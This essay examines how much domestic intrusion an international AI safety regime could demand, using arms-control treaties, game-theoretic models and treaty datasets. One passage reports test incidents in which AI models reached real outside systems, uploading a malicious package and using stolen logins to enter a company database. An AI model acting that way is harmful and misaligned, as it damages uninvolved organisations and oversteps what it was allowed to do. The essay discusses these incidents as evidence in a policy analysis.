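# How much domestic intrusion an international AI safety regime can demand from states

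## What inspection asks of a state, and why AI raises the question

An international AI safety regime would be a set of rules that governments agree on for building and using powerful AI systems, with some way to check that each government keeps them. No such regime exists yet, though people have proposed several. The checking, called verification, can rely on records that a state hands over or on monitoring from outside its territory. Under the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, inspectors also visit sites in person. Intrusion means what a state must let inspectors enter, see or copy on its territory, whom it must let them question, and how little say it has over when they come. Nobody knows how much intrusion states would accept for AI safety, and most of the evidence comes from treaties about other technologies.

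### Consent and withdrawal

Inspectors enter a state because the state once agreed to let them. The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A treaty binds the states that joined it, and they have to perform it in good faith. It creates no obligations for a state that stayed out. If one side obtained the other's signature by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter, the treaty is void. The wording of that rule covers force and nothing milder, so a government that signed because a rival threatened to cut off its supply of chips would, on the face of the text, still have consented. (The UN Security Council can impose inspections without a new treaty, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto any such move.)

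States consent to inspection once, when they join a treaty, and that consent covers later visits that nobody has yet thought of. The clearest case is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The other party "shall permit" the visit, according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A government that doesn't want inspectors in a particular building therefore has to object before it joins.

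A state that has joined a treaty can usually leave it. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Duration and Withdrawal* page says that a party to the chemical treaty may withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must state what those events are, but it judges for itself whether they qualify. The Vienna Convention's default for treaties with no exit clause is stricter. A party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it has to give twelve months' notice. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to pick a notice period. A state with its chips already installed could do a lot with them in 90 days, but a much longer period would put off some of the governments whose signatures matter most.

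### Six questions about intrusion

"Intrusive" covers several demands, and a state may readily accept one but withdraw over another. Six questions are useful for assessing any inspection system: who inspects, where inspectors may go, how much notice they give, what they may see or copy, who can refuse, and what follows a refusal.

Two existing inspection systems differ greatly in how much they demand from states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets out the rules for routine inspections. The rules for chemical challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

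| Question | Routine nuclear inspection | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | IAEA staff, each of whom the state has agreed to | OPCW staff, with no nationals of the accusing or the accused state |
| Where may they go? | Only "strategic points" that the state and the agency have settled beforehand | Any facility or location |
| How much notice? | 24 hours for plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, a week elsewhere; some visits come unannounced | 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
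| What may they see or copy? | Records, measurements of the material, seals and cameras | Facts that bear on the accusation; the team may not keep anything else |
| Who can refuse? | The state, where the agency wants to go beyond routine access | Three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, within 12 hours, if the request is frivolous or abusive |
| What follows a refusal? | The agency's Board of Governors takes up the matter | The Council can take grave cases to the UN Security Council |

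The answers interact, so it is risky to judge a system by any one of them. Chemical inspectors can give as little as twelve hours' notice, but the host can dispute the perimeter they request and has up to 108 hours after they land to let them inside. With the minimum notice, they may not get in until five days after the first warning. While they wait, they watch the exits, log and photograph the traffic, and may take air and soil samples around the edge. This is a reasonable compromise for chemical weapons, since shells are heavy and nerve agent leaves residues.

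The written rules give the least guidance on what happens after a state refuses inspection. Iran is the current example. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that Iran had given the agency no access to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. On 19 November 2026, about seventeen months later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran at the agency's board and accused it of "stonewalling". Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The case is an odd one to generalise from, because the bombing came before this refusal and became the reason for it. Still, a determined state can evidently keep inspectors out for a long time, and the pressure on it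 may come from outside the treaty.

Rules on where inspectors may go distinguish declared sites, which the state has reported as covered by the agreement, from undeclared sites, which it has not reported but where others suspect covered activity. Inspectors at declared sites can confirm that the state's list is correct, but they learn much less about whether it is complete. The IAEA sought wider access in the 1990s because of this gap, after hidden nuclear work was discovered in states already under safeguards.

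Managed access is the usual compromise on what inspectors may see. The host may cover, remove or restrict sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. The chemical annex lists examples: removing papers from offices, shrouding equipment, logging off computers, and limiting the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present or absent. The host must then make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate that whatever it covered has nothing to do with the accusation. A test that returns only "present" or "absent" is an attractive model for checking a secret computer system. Letting the host log off its computers would work badly in an AI inspection, because inspectors would be there to examine them.

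States can do some checking without a visit. National technical means are a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and they work without the watched state's permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply the term to AI and extend it to customs records, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. They consider heat the most promising signal because large computing sites give off a lot of heat that is hard to hide. They also list ways to evade each method. A state could put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where heavy energy use attracts no attention. Outside monitoring can therefore raise a suspicion, but settling it will often take a visit.

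### What there is to inspect in AI

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses networked computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. AI chips are specialised processors that do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of the processing an AI model requires. "Compute" often refers to both these chips and the processing done on them.

A training run produces a model by having chips process a vast body of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Those numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them after training has the model. Answering users' questions with a finished model is a different job, but the same chips can often do both. So an inspector who counts the machines in a data centre learns how much computing could happen there but very little about what is happening. Wasil and colleagues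 think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity before they could spot a forbidden training run in a known data centre.

Model weights raise a problem that did not arise under the chemical rules. Under the annex, inspectors at the perimeter may check vehicles leaving a site, but not the people leaving it or their personal cars. That matters little for a stock of shells, but a set of model weights fits on storage that one person can carry, and can also be sent out over a network.

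This is why most proposals start with the hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that developers themselves struggle to verify many properties of their most advanced models, let alone prove them to somebody else. Chips are easier to verify because they are physical objects, large collections of them are hard to miss, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The board thinks outsiders could check, now or fairly soon, how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and use. Inspectors would at least have a number to check under a rule about the size of training runs, but almost nothing to measure under a rule that "no model may be deceptive."

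A compute threshold can quickly become outdated, though. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the usual unit, which is one basic arithmetic operation. According to the advisory board, the compute used to train frontier models had doubled about every six months for a decade. If that pace held, a threshold set at the size of the largest runs in 2024 would be one-sixteenth the size of the largest runs two years later, and many more developers would have crossed it. Unless someone kept raising the threshold, a treaty that began by inspecting a handful of sites would end up inspecting a great many, without anyone having agreed to more intrusion.

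### The case for a regime, and why it could not rest on trust

Some supporters of a regime fear that AI systems will escape human control, and others fear that criminals or armies will misuse them. The advisory board is mainly concerned about an arms race that destabilises relations between major powers. These concerns affect where inspectors would go. A limit on training runs would send them to data centres, while a rule on military uses would send them to bases and ministries, which no government wants inspected.

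Events in 2026 lent some support to the first worry. The AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had put them online. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that several OpenAI models had also reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing.

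How far this supports an international regime is debatable. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and it found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own or hid what they did. A sceptic can reasonably answer that the remedy is careful testing and a competent national regulator. But Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the organisations the models broke into had no part in the tests. Wasil and colleagues argue that states racing one another may not leave enough time to develop safeguards. A national regulator that slows its own companies does not slow foreign ones. Anthropic says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development".

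Verifiability matters because rival governments have little reason to take each other's word. If one keeps a promise to hold back while the other cheats, it loses ground in a technology that both regard as a matter of national security, and the cheating might involve only running a different program in an ordinary-looking building. Wasil and colleagues therefore expect states to prefer rules they can check, and they want the checks to give warning before a cheating state gains any meaningful advantage. Developers' reports about themselves do not meet this standard, and the advisory board says that they do not replace outside verification. Rivals may also distrust the monitoring equipment, so the board would have several countries audit it for hidden "backdoors". However, access good enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets useful to a rival.

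### Where the evidence comes from

No state has yet had to open its AI data centres under a treaty of this kind, so all the evidence about what states would accept is indirect. Political scientists use formal models to work out mathematically when a self-interested state would let inspectors in. These models can identify the conditions that matter, but their results are only as good as their assumptions about burdens and fears, which nobody has measured for AI. Researchers also compile coded treaty data by scoring many agreements on how they check compliance. These data reflect governments' actual choices but are weak on the agreements that negotiators gave up on, which may be the ones where the proposed inspections were too intrusive.

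The histories of nuclear and chemical inspection show what states did after signing a treaty, when inspectors arrived or their own legislatures wrote the implementing laws. They are an imperfect guide to AI because uranium and nerve agent are much easier to recognise than a forbidden computation. Human-rights monitoring is an even looser comparison but is relevant because it concerns how a government treats its own population, which would be the issue if a regime tried to cover a state's use of AI for domestic surveillance.

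Engineering studies are about AI directly. They can establish the least an inspector would need to see, and so how much a treaty must demand, but a technically modest demand can still be politically impossible. Draft agreements and the responses to them come closest to showing how much intrusion a regime can demand. They are also the easiest to read too much into, since a government can welcome or denounce inspection without consequence until it is asked to sign a treaty.

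## Formal models of why states accept or refuse inspection

Some governments that mean to keep an agreement still refuse inspection, even though inspections cost little compared with an arms race and a clean report would reassure their rivals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), explains this with a formal model, a simplified game in which two self-interested states each choose their best move given what the other will do.

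### The game

In the basic version, one state, the host, may arm in secret, and another, the watcher, wants to prevent this. In every round they divide something both want, such as territory or influence. The watcher starts the round by either offering the host a share or taking a "costly action", such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, then decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs something and may fail. If it succeeds, everyone knows, because the host gains by showing off its new strength. If it fails, the watcher may detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so when the host is open.

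Accepting inspection can also weaken the host state. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may notice where a base is vulnerable or recruit a spy, which would help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict between proving compliance and protecting security the transparency-security trade-off.

If the two states make no deal, the host refuses inspection and arms, and the watcher either tolerates this or attacks. The host stays closed to protect its chances in a war. It is not trying to hide the arming, which the watcher already assumes, as Coe and Vaynman point out in the article's online appendix. Refusing inspection is therefore poor evidence that a state is arming, as the United States discovered in Iraq after 2003.

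### Deals without inspectors

The simplest way out is a "closed deal". The host promises not to arm, the watcher rewards it with a larger share, and the watcher relies on national technical means to catch any cheating. Under Proposition 2 such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round, and k is what the attempt costs. G is how much better off the host would be with its new weapons than under the watcher's punishment. Payoffs that arrive a round later are multiplied by δ, a number below 1. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is everything the two states save by avoiding the arms race or war, which is the most the watcher could offer for good behaviour. The host loses that reward if its cheating is exposed, either because the attempt succeeds or because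 the watcher detects a failed attempt, which it does with probability τ.

It follows (Corollary 1) that a closed deal needs enough outside monitoring to offset the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest sufficient level of detection the transparency requirement. It rises when a state could arm quickly and when the new arms would matter a lot. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when the other side already has a hundred. Something similar may hold for AI, since one hidden training run would be far more valuable under a halt to all advanced training than under a generous cap.

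### Deals with inspectors

If outside monitoring falls short, the host can offer an "open deal" and let inspectors in. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for this. The first is that the inequality above holds with the higher chance of detection that inspectors bring, and sometimes with a harsher penalty, since the watcher could now strike a host whose secrets it knows. The second is that the watcher's best payoff from attacking or out-arming the open host, plus the host's best payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, does not exceed the total they have to share. If it does, no division can keep both states in the deal.

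Corollary 2 covers the case where inspections leak nothing useful. In the model, a deal is then always possible, however tempting cheating may be, even if detection is imperfect. If the watcher can see everything, a host that starts to cheat only returns both states to where they would have been without a deal, so the watcher risks nothing by trying one.

The difficulty returns when inspection leaks information that the watcher can exploit. Under Corollary 3, an open deal exists only if the level of detection needed to deter the host is no higher than the level at which the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. Sometimes the first level is higher than the second, and no open deal is possible.

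How much inspection a state will accept depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier in secretive states, at military-run sites, and at places that help keep the regime in power. A data centre that serves only commercial customers would be much easier to open to inspectors than one that also serves an intelligence agency.

### An illustration with numbers

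The following figures are illustrative and are not Coe and Vaynman's own inequality. Suppose the host gains 3 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 2 if the watcher catches it. If the chance of detection is p, the host's average gain from cheating is 3(1 − p) − 2p, which falls to zero at p = 0.6, so detection must be at least 0.6 to deter cheating. Suppose also that the deal is worth 1.4 to the host and that leaks reduce this value by 2p. The host's benefit then falls to zero at p = 0.7, so any level of detection between 0.6 and 0.7 suits both states. If leaks instead reduce the value by 4p, the host refuses any level above 0.35, and no deal exists.

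Changing the other numbers shows what might rescue the second case.

| Assumption | Floor | Ceiling | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks cost 2 times the detection level | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Leaks cost 4 times the detection level | 0.6 | 0.35 | No |
| As above, but being caught costs 6 | 0.33 | 0.35 | Barely |
| Leaks cost 4 times, but satellites already supply 0.4 of the detection and leak nothing | 0.6 | 0.75 | Yes |
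| Leaks cost nothing, and cheating gains 30 | 0.94 | None | Yes |

The satellite row matters most for AI. Even when outside monitoring cannot settle whether a state is complying, it reduces how much inspectors need to find out, and only the inspectors' part of the monitoring leaks secrets. The illustration simplifies the model in one important way: it treats leaks as harmful to the host in themselves, whereas in the model the harm comes from what the watcher does with the secrets. A watcher that could commit to not using them would therefore raise the ceiling. For AI, informed people disagree sharply about how much a state would gain from cheating.

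### The interwar and Cold War evidence

Coe and Vaynman checked the model against negotiations over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

Between the wars the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. The naval treaties had no inspections. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. France would not sign limits on either without inspectors.

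The Allies had shown that inspection was feasible by supervising Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it had worked. Britain refused to accept the same treatment because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. A leak could have damaged relations even with friendly states, since France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

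In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both superpowers' missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately concluded that they couldn't accept them either. SALT I, the arms-limitation agreement of 1972, was quite similar but had no inspections, because spy satellites could by then do the checking. Launchers were easier to see by satellite than missiles, so the agreement limited launchers. An AI treaty may likewise end up limiting whatever outsiders can count. The superpowers finally accepted inspectors in the INF Treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles, after narrowing what inspectors could see.

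Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison is flawed, because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons and so given Moscow another reason to refuse. They also judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can always cite the need to protect secrets. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

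Coe and Vaynman note that arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but this does not mean it caused 40% of the spending.

Three things could ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting the host's security: better sensors for watching from outside, more open societies, and a third party that inspects and reports only whether the state is complying. The third party would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted it, but a host may fear that its rival has agents among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly had in Iraq.

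### Telling a weapon from its civilian twin

How harsh the trade-off is depends a good deal on the technology. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI verification, Daley (2026) draws on two scales that Vaynman devised with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. When the two are hard to tell apart, closer inspection is needed. The second, integration, is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When it is widely used, an inspector who comes to see one use will see many others.

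| | Few other uses | Woven into everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships, tanks, aircraft: treaties that rely on outside monitoring or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no limits |

Anti-satellite weapons illustrate the problem in the bottom right-hand corner. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans said the Shuttle would never be used as a weapon but couldn't work out how to prove it. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s. Yet the same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, so bad relations can't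 fully explain the failures.

AI software seems to belong in the same category. The same model can write code for a bank or an army, and checking which one it serves could require looking inside systems that do many other things. Vaynman and Volpe expected the obstacles to be insurmountable and suggested that governments limit how states behave with AI instead of what they possess. They were extrapolating from cases that were all weapons or the vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out technologies that only make other weapons work better, a category that includes most military AI.

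Daley places the computing behind advanced AI somewhere in the middle. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, but the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and intelligence analysis. A treaty could avoid having to tell these apart by capping all large training runs. Such a treaty would score well on the first scale, but it would restrict civilian as well as military work, and inspectors would still have to enter facilities that also do unrelated work.

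### Upheaval as an opening

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms control becomes more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes outsiders less sure that a rival's old policy will continue. If she is right, domestic politics can change the prospects for inspecting a weapon faster than technology alone would.

A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat on any deal will not sign one. Suppose the rival then changes leaders and the estimate falls towards 50%. The government still doesn't trust the rival, but a deal now has a fair chance of holding, and it becomes worth trying as long as inspectors can catch the rival if it cheats. Vaynman calls this path "risking", and it leads to intrusive agreements. In "hedging", states that trusted each other enough to rely on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and write it down,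 with light reporting requirements.

The INF Treaty is her leading example. At the time, new leaders were coming to power in Moscow, Reagan was in trouble over Iran–Contra, and each side had doubts about the other. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. In the doctoral thesis behind the book, she used data from 1816 to 2007 and found that domestic volatility made an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes.

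This is encouraging for AI, since leaders change far more often than technologies become easy to inspect. It suggests having a workable draft of an inspection agreement ready before the next change. But the argument is mostly about the state watching the upheaval. The state going through it could receive more offers of a deal but accept fewer inspectors, because a government facing unrest has more to fear from foreigners seeing how it keeps order. Coe and Vaynman count sites connected with internal security among the riskiest to open.

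### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would require on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

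Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's large training runs without requiring either to stop developing AI. This is more modest than a cap and probably easier to win support for.

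Even so, he expects a vicious circle. The inspected state worries about espionage and restricts the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and makes the worry about espionage worse. AI speeds this up, because the analysis used to detect a forbidden run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from the same records.

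The last step of Daley's argument is the weakest, because better analysis shrinks the room for a deal only if it improves spying faster than checking, and Daley doesn't estimate how fast either improves. Suppose better analysis doubles both what the watcher can detect from a given record and what it can infer about other matters. The host can then hand over half as many records for the same assurance, and the amount leaked per unit of detection stays the same, so the ceiling in the illustration above doesn't move. Daley's argument about time is stronger. A watcher needs today's records for today's check, but it can keep them and learn more from them with the tools available in five years.

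Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. Engineers have made some progress on narrow tasks. Daley acknowledges that its feasibility for a whole treaty, against a hostile intelligence service, is conjecture.

### Where the models are weakest

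The model treats each state as a single actor with one set of secrets. Coe and Vaynman defend this simplification by treating American disputes over arms control as disagreements about how likely and how serious Soviet cheating would be. Without the trade-off between transparency and security, they argue, the two countries could have adopted enough monitoring to satisfy the most suspicious faction.

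Their own Soviet evidence fits this less well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, opposed inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because they would expose weak and disorganised divisions. He said inspectors would "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. They had come to think that the army was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment, and inspections would even help Mikhail Gorbachev see what his own military was doing. Inspections would have exposed the same secrets as before, but the leaders now gave less weight to the army's wish to keep them.

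This matters for AI because many of the secrets belong to companies. As Daley notes, laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of a monitoring regime, and each has something different to hide. A government might accept inspections that its companies hate, or reject inspections it would otherwise tolerate because the companies lobbied hard enough. The model does not predict which is more likely.

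Two technical assumptions also look shaky. First, Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because honest hosts would be punished too. The rate could be high if permitted and forbidden training look alike from outside. Second, they assume that a state can't arm very much in a single round, which gives the watcher time to respond. But a hidden training run might finish before anyone reacts, and the trained AI model can be copied. Daley therefore wants checks that work during training.

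A bigger problem is that the model assumes there is something to gain from restraint. Arming in the game produces only bargaining power, so a race is always a waste and avoiding it always leaves savings to share. That describes battleships fairly well, but AI also produces medicines, software and profits, and a state that gives up a training run gives those up as well. Coe and Vaynman touch on this in a footnote about the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but very expensive. The model does not cover deals of that sort, which include a cap on all large training runs.

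A state that expects to win may also doubt that the savings are real. Daley concedes that if a big enough lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to join even his modest warning system. Some American commentators, such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose limits outright. A government that agreed with them would reject a treaty however little inspection it required.

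## What coded treaty data show about intrusive inspection

Formal models predict when a state should accept inspectors. To find out how often states have accepted them, researchers code treaties by answering the same questions about each one and recording the answers in a table.

Vaynman's catalogue of about 225 agreements since 1713 is the longest of these tables. By her count, arms control is only somewhat more common than war between states. She includes any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for, so her list covers demilitarised zones and even terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden has a shorter list of 128 agreements since 1817, with much more detail on inspection.

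### How the Uppsala database works

A group led by the peace researcher Magnus Öberg built the database, released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Separate datasets cover the agreements, the weapons and facilities they deal with, and the links between them. The Verified Compliance Mechanism Dataset is the one relevant to intrusion. A mechanism is a single arrangement for checking compliance, such as a right to visit missile bases, and one treaty can have several. For each mechanism, the coders recorded who inspects, what the check is for, and what the inspectors may access.

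The dataset's 99 mechanisms, which date from 1959 to 2015, come from only 31 of the 128 agreements, though one team that used the dataset counted 33. About three quarters of the agreements therefore have no verified mechanism.

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre invited people to use the data to draw lessons for AI, and about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students took part. The centre's *Research Sprint* (2026) invitation asked teams of two to four to pick a ready-made question, work on it for two days and present a blog post, policy brief or chart. The database took years to build, but the analyses are two-day projects, so the simple counts are more trustworthy than the interpretations.

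### Who inspects

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, sorted the 99 mechanisms by inspector. Two-party treaties rely almost entirely on the parties inspecting each other.

| Who inspects | Two-party treaties | Treaties with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| All mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

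Ten of the 18 institutional mechanisms in the larger treaties belong to a body the treaty created, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW. The other eight use a body that already existed.

Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, give two reasons why larger treaties turn to institutions. The first is that visits between states become harder to organise as membership grows. A treaty with ten members has 45 pairs of states, and one with 190 has nearly 18,000. The second is that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They conclude that institutional inspectors have a strong precedent for a multilateral AI treaty. This slightly overstates the precedent, since the parties do the inspecting in slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms too.

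Institutions have their clearest role in handling accusations. Chennery and colleagues found 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, nine run by institutions and four by the parties. Institutions run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms in the dataset, so challenges make up more than two fifths of theirs, compared with four of the 78 that the parties run. Institutions also tend to get access to whole areas, while states inspecting each other get a closer look at particular items.

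This pattern makes sense if states fear what a rival might learn by moving freely around a site. A rival can measure an agreed missile without learning much about the rest of the base. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would let the United States and China examine each other's declared chips closely, and would leave the search for undeclared data centres to international staff. That division of labour is plausible, but 13 challenge mechanisms are a small sample to base it on.

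The 99 mechanisms are also not separate decisions, because negotiators write all the mechanisms in a treaty together. Several of the two-party treaties are between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% figure may largely describe how those two governments dealt with each other.

The data can also be incomplete, so a count of zero does not prove that a type of clause has never been used. Leklem and Maheshwari counted ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in two-party treaties. They infer that a multilateral AI treaty protecting such monitoring would be novel. But Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, contains both prohibitions. This precedent is useful for AI because a promise not to hide a data centre's heat or power supply would burden a state much less than opening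 the building.

### Agreements with no oversight

Governments often sign arms agreements with no means of checking them. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements they studied into four levels. The highest is verified compliance, in which somebody other than the state itself checks. The next two are self-reporting that nobody checks and a right to raise concerns. Nearly 40% of the agreements, about 50, fall into the lowest level, which has none of these.

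Their heading describes this as 40% of regulated *weapons*, which the data cannot support, because one type of weapon, such as nuclear weapons, may fall under several agreements, some with inspectors and some without. Some agreements without inspectors, like the interwar naval treaties, did not need them, so a lack of inspection doesn't always mean that states lacked the nerve to require it.

Tefera and colleagues describe verified compliance as confirmation by an independent body with access rights, but their own examples don't fit that description. The SALT agreements relied on each superpower's satellites, and under the INF Treaty American and Soviet officials inspected each other's sites. The top category therefore includes both treaties that let foreign inspectors into military sites and treaties that don't.

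Tefera and colleagues also found that verified agreements cluster in time. Seventeen date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. One of those two was New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. They think that verification requires mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that this moment has passed. Vaynman's theory suggests another explanation for the 1990s cluster, since she thinks upheavals like the Soviet collapse open the way to strictly monitored deals. Counting treaties by decade can't tell these explanations apart. It also misses states that accept tougher inspection under an existing treaty, as many have by joining the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model that gives the agency wider information and access.

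### A score for verification intensity

The most ambitious project tried to put a number on how strong each treaty's verification is. Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- how many verification mechanisms the treaty has (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or reject them (1.5)
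- how many phases of the weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the treaty provides for national technical means

The last two count for less because Miars and colleagues regard them as institutional architecture that does not directly verify anything. That description fits national technical means poorly, since they were the only means of verification under SALT I.

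| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
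| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Miars and colleagues found that more dangerous weapons get stricter verification on average, with treaties on high-risk weapons scoring 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones. But the scores in the table differ by up to 45 points, so a weapon's danger is only a rough guide to how closely anyone checks it. The data cover 31 treaties, so moving two or three from one risk group to the other could change the gap noticeably.

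The outliers are more useful than the average. Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, yet the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Tefera and colleagues note that major powers blocked an attempt to add one in 2001. Open Skies scores higher than the average high-risk treaty, although it limits no weapons. Miars and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiation explains such cases better than the danger does. If they are right, convincing governments that advanced AI is extremely dangerous would not be enough to get inspectors into data centres. The biological weapons case is also the closer parallel to AI, because in both fields forbidden work can look like permitted work.

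They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that each side could demand strict checks of the other and had reason to. In a 1988 remark quoted by Vaynman, George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they required against the effect on America's own security. The United States would have to accept at home whatever it asked of the Soviet Union. Symmetry does not explain the JCPOA, however. Iran accepted inspections under that deal, while the other powers offered relief from sanctions but opened nothing of their own to inspectors. This suggests that a state may accept one-sided intrusion if it gets enough in return.

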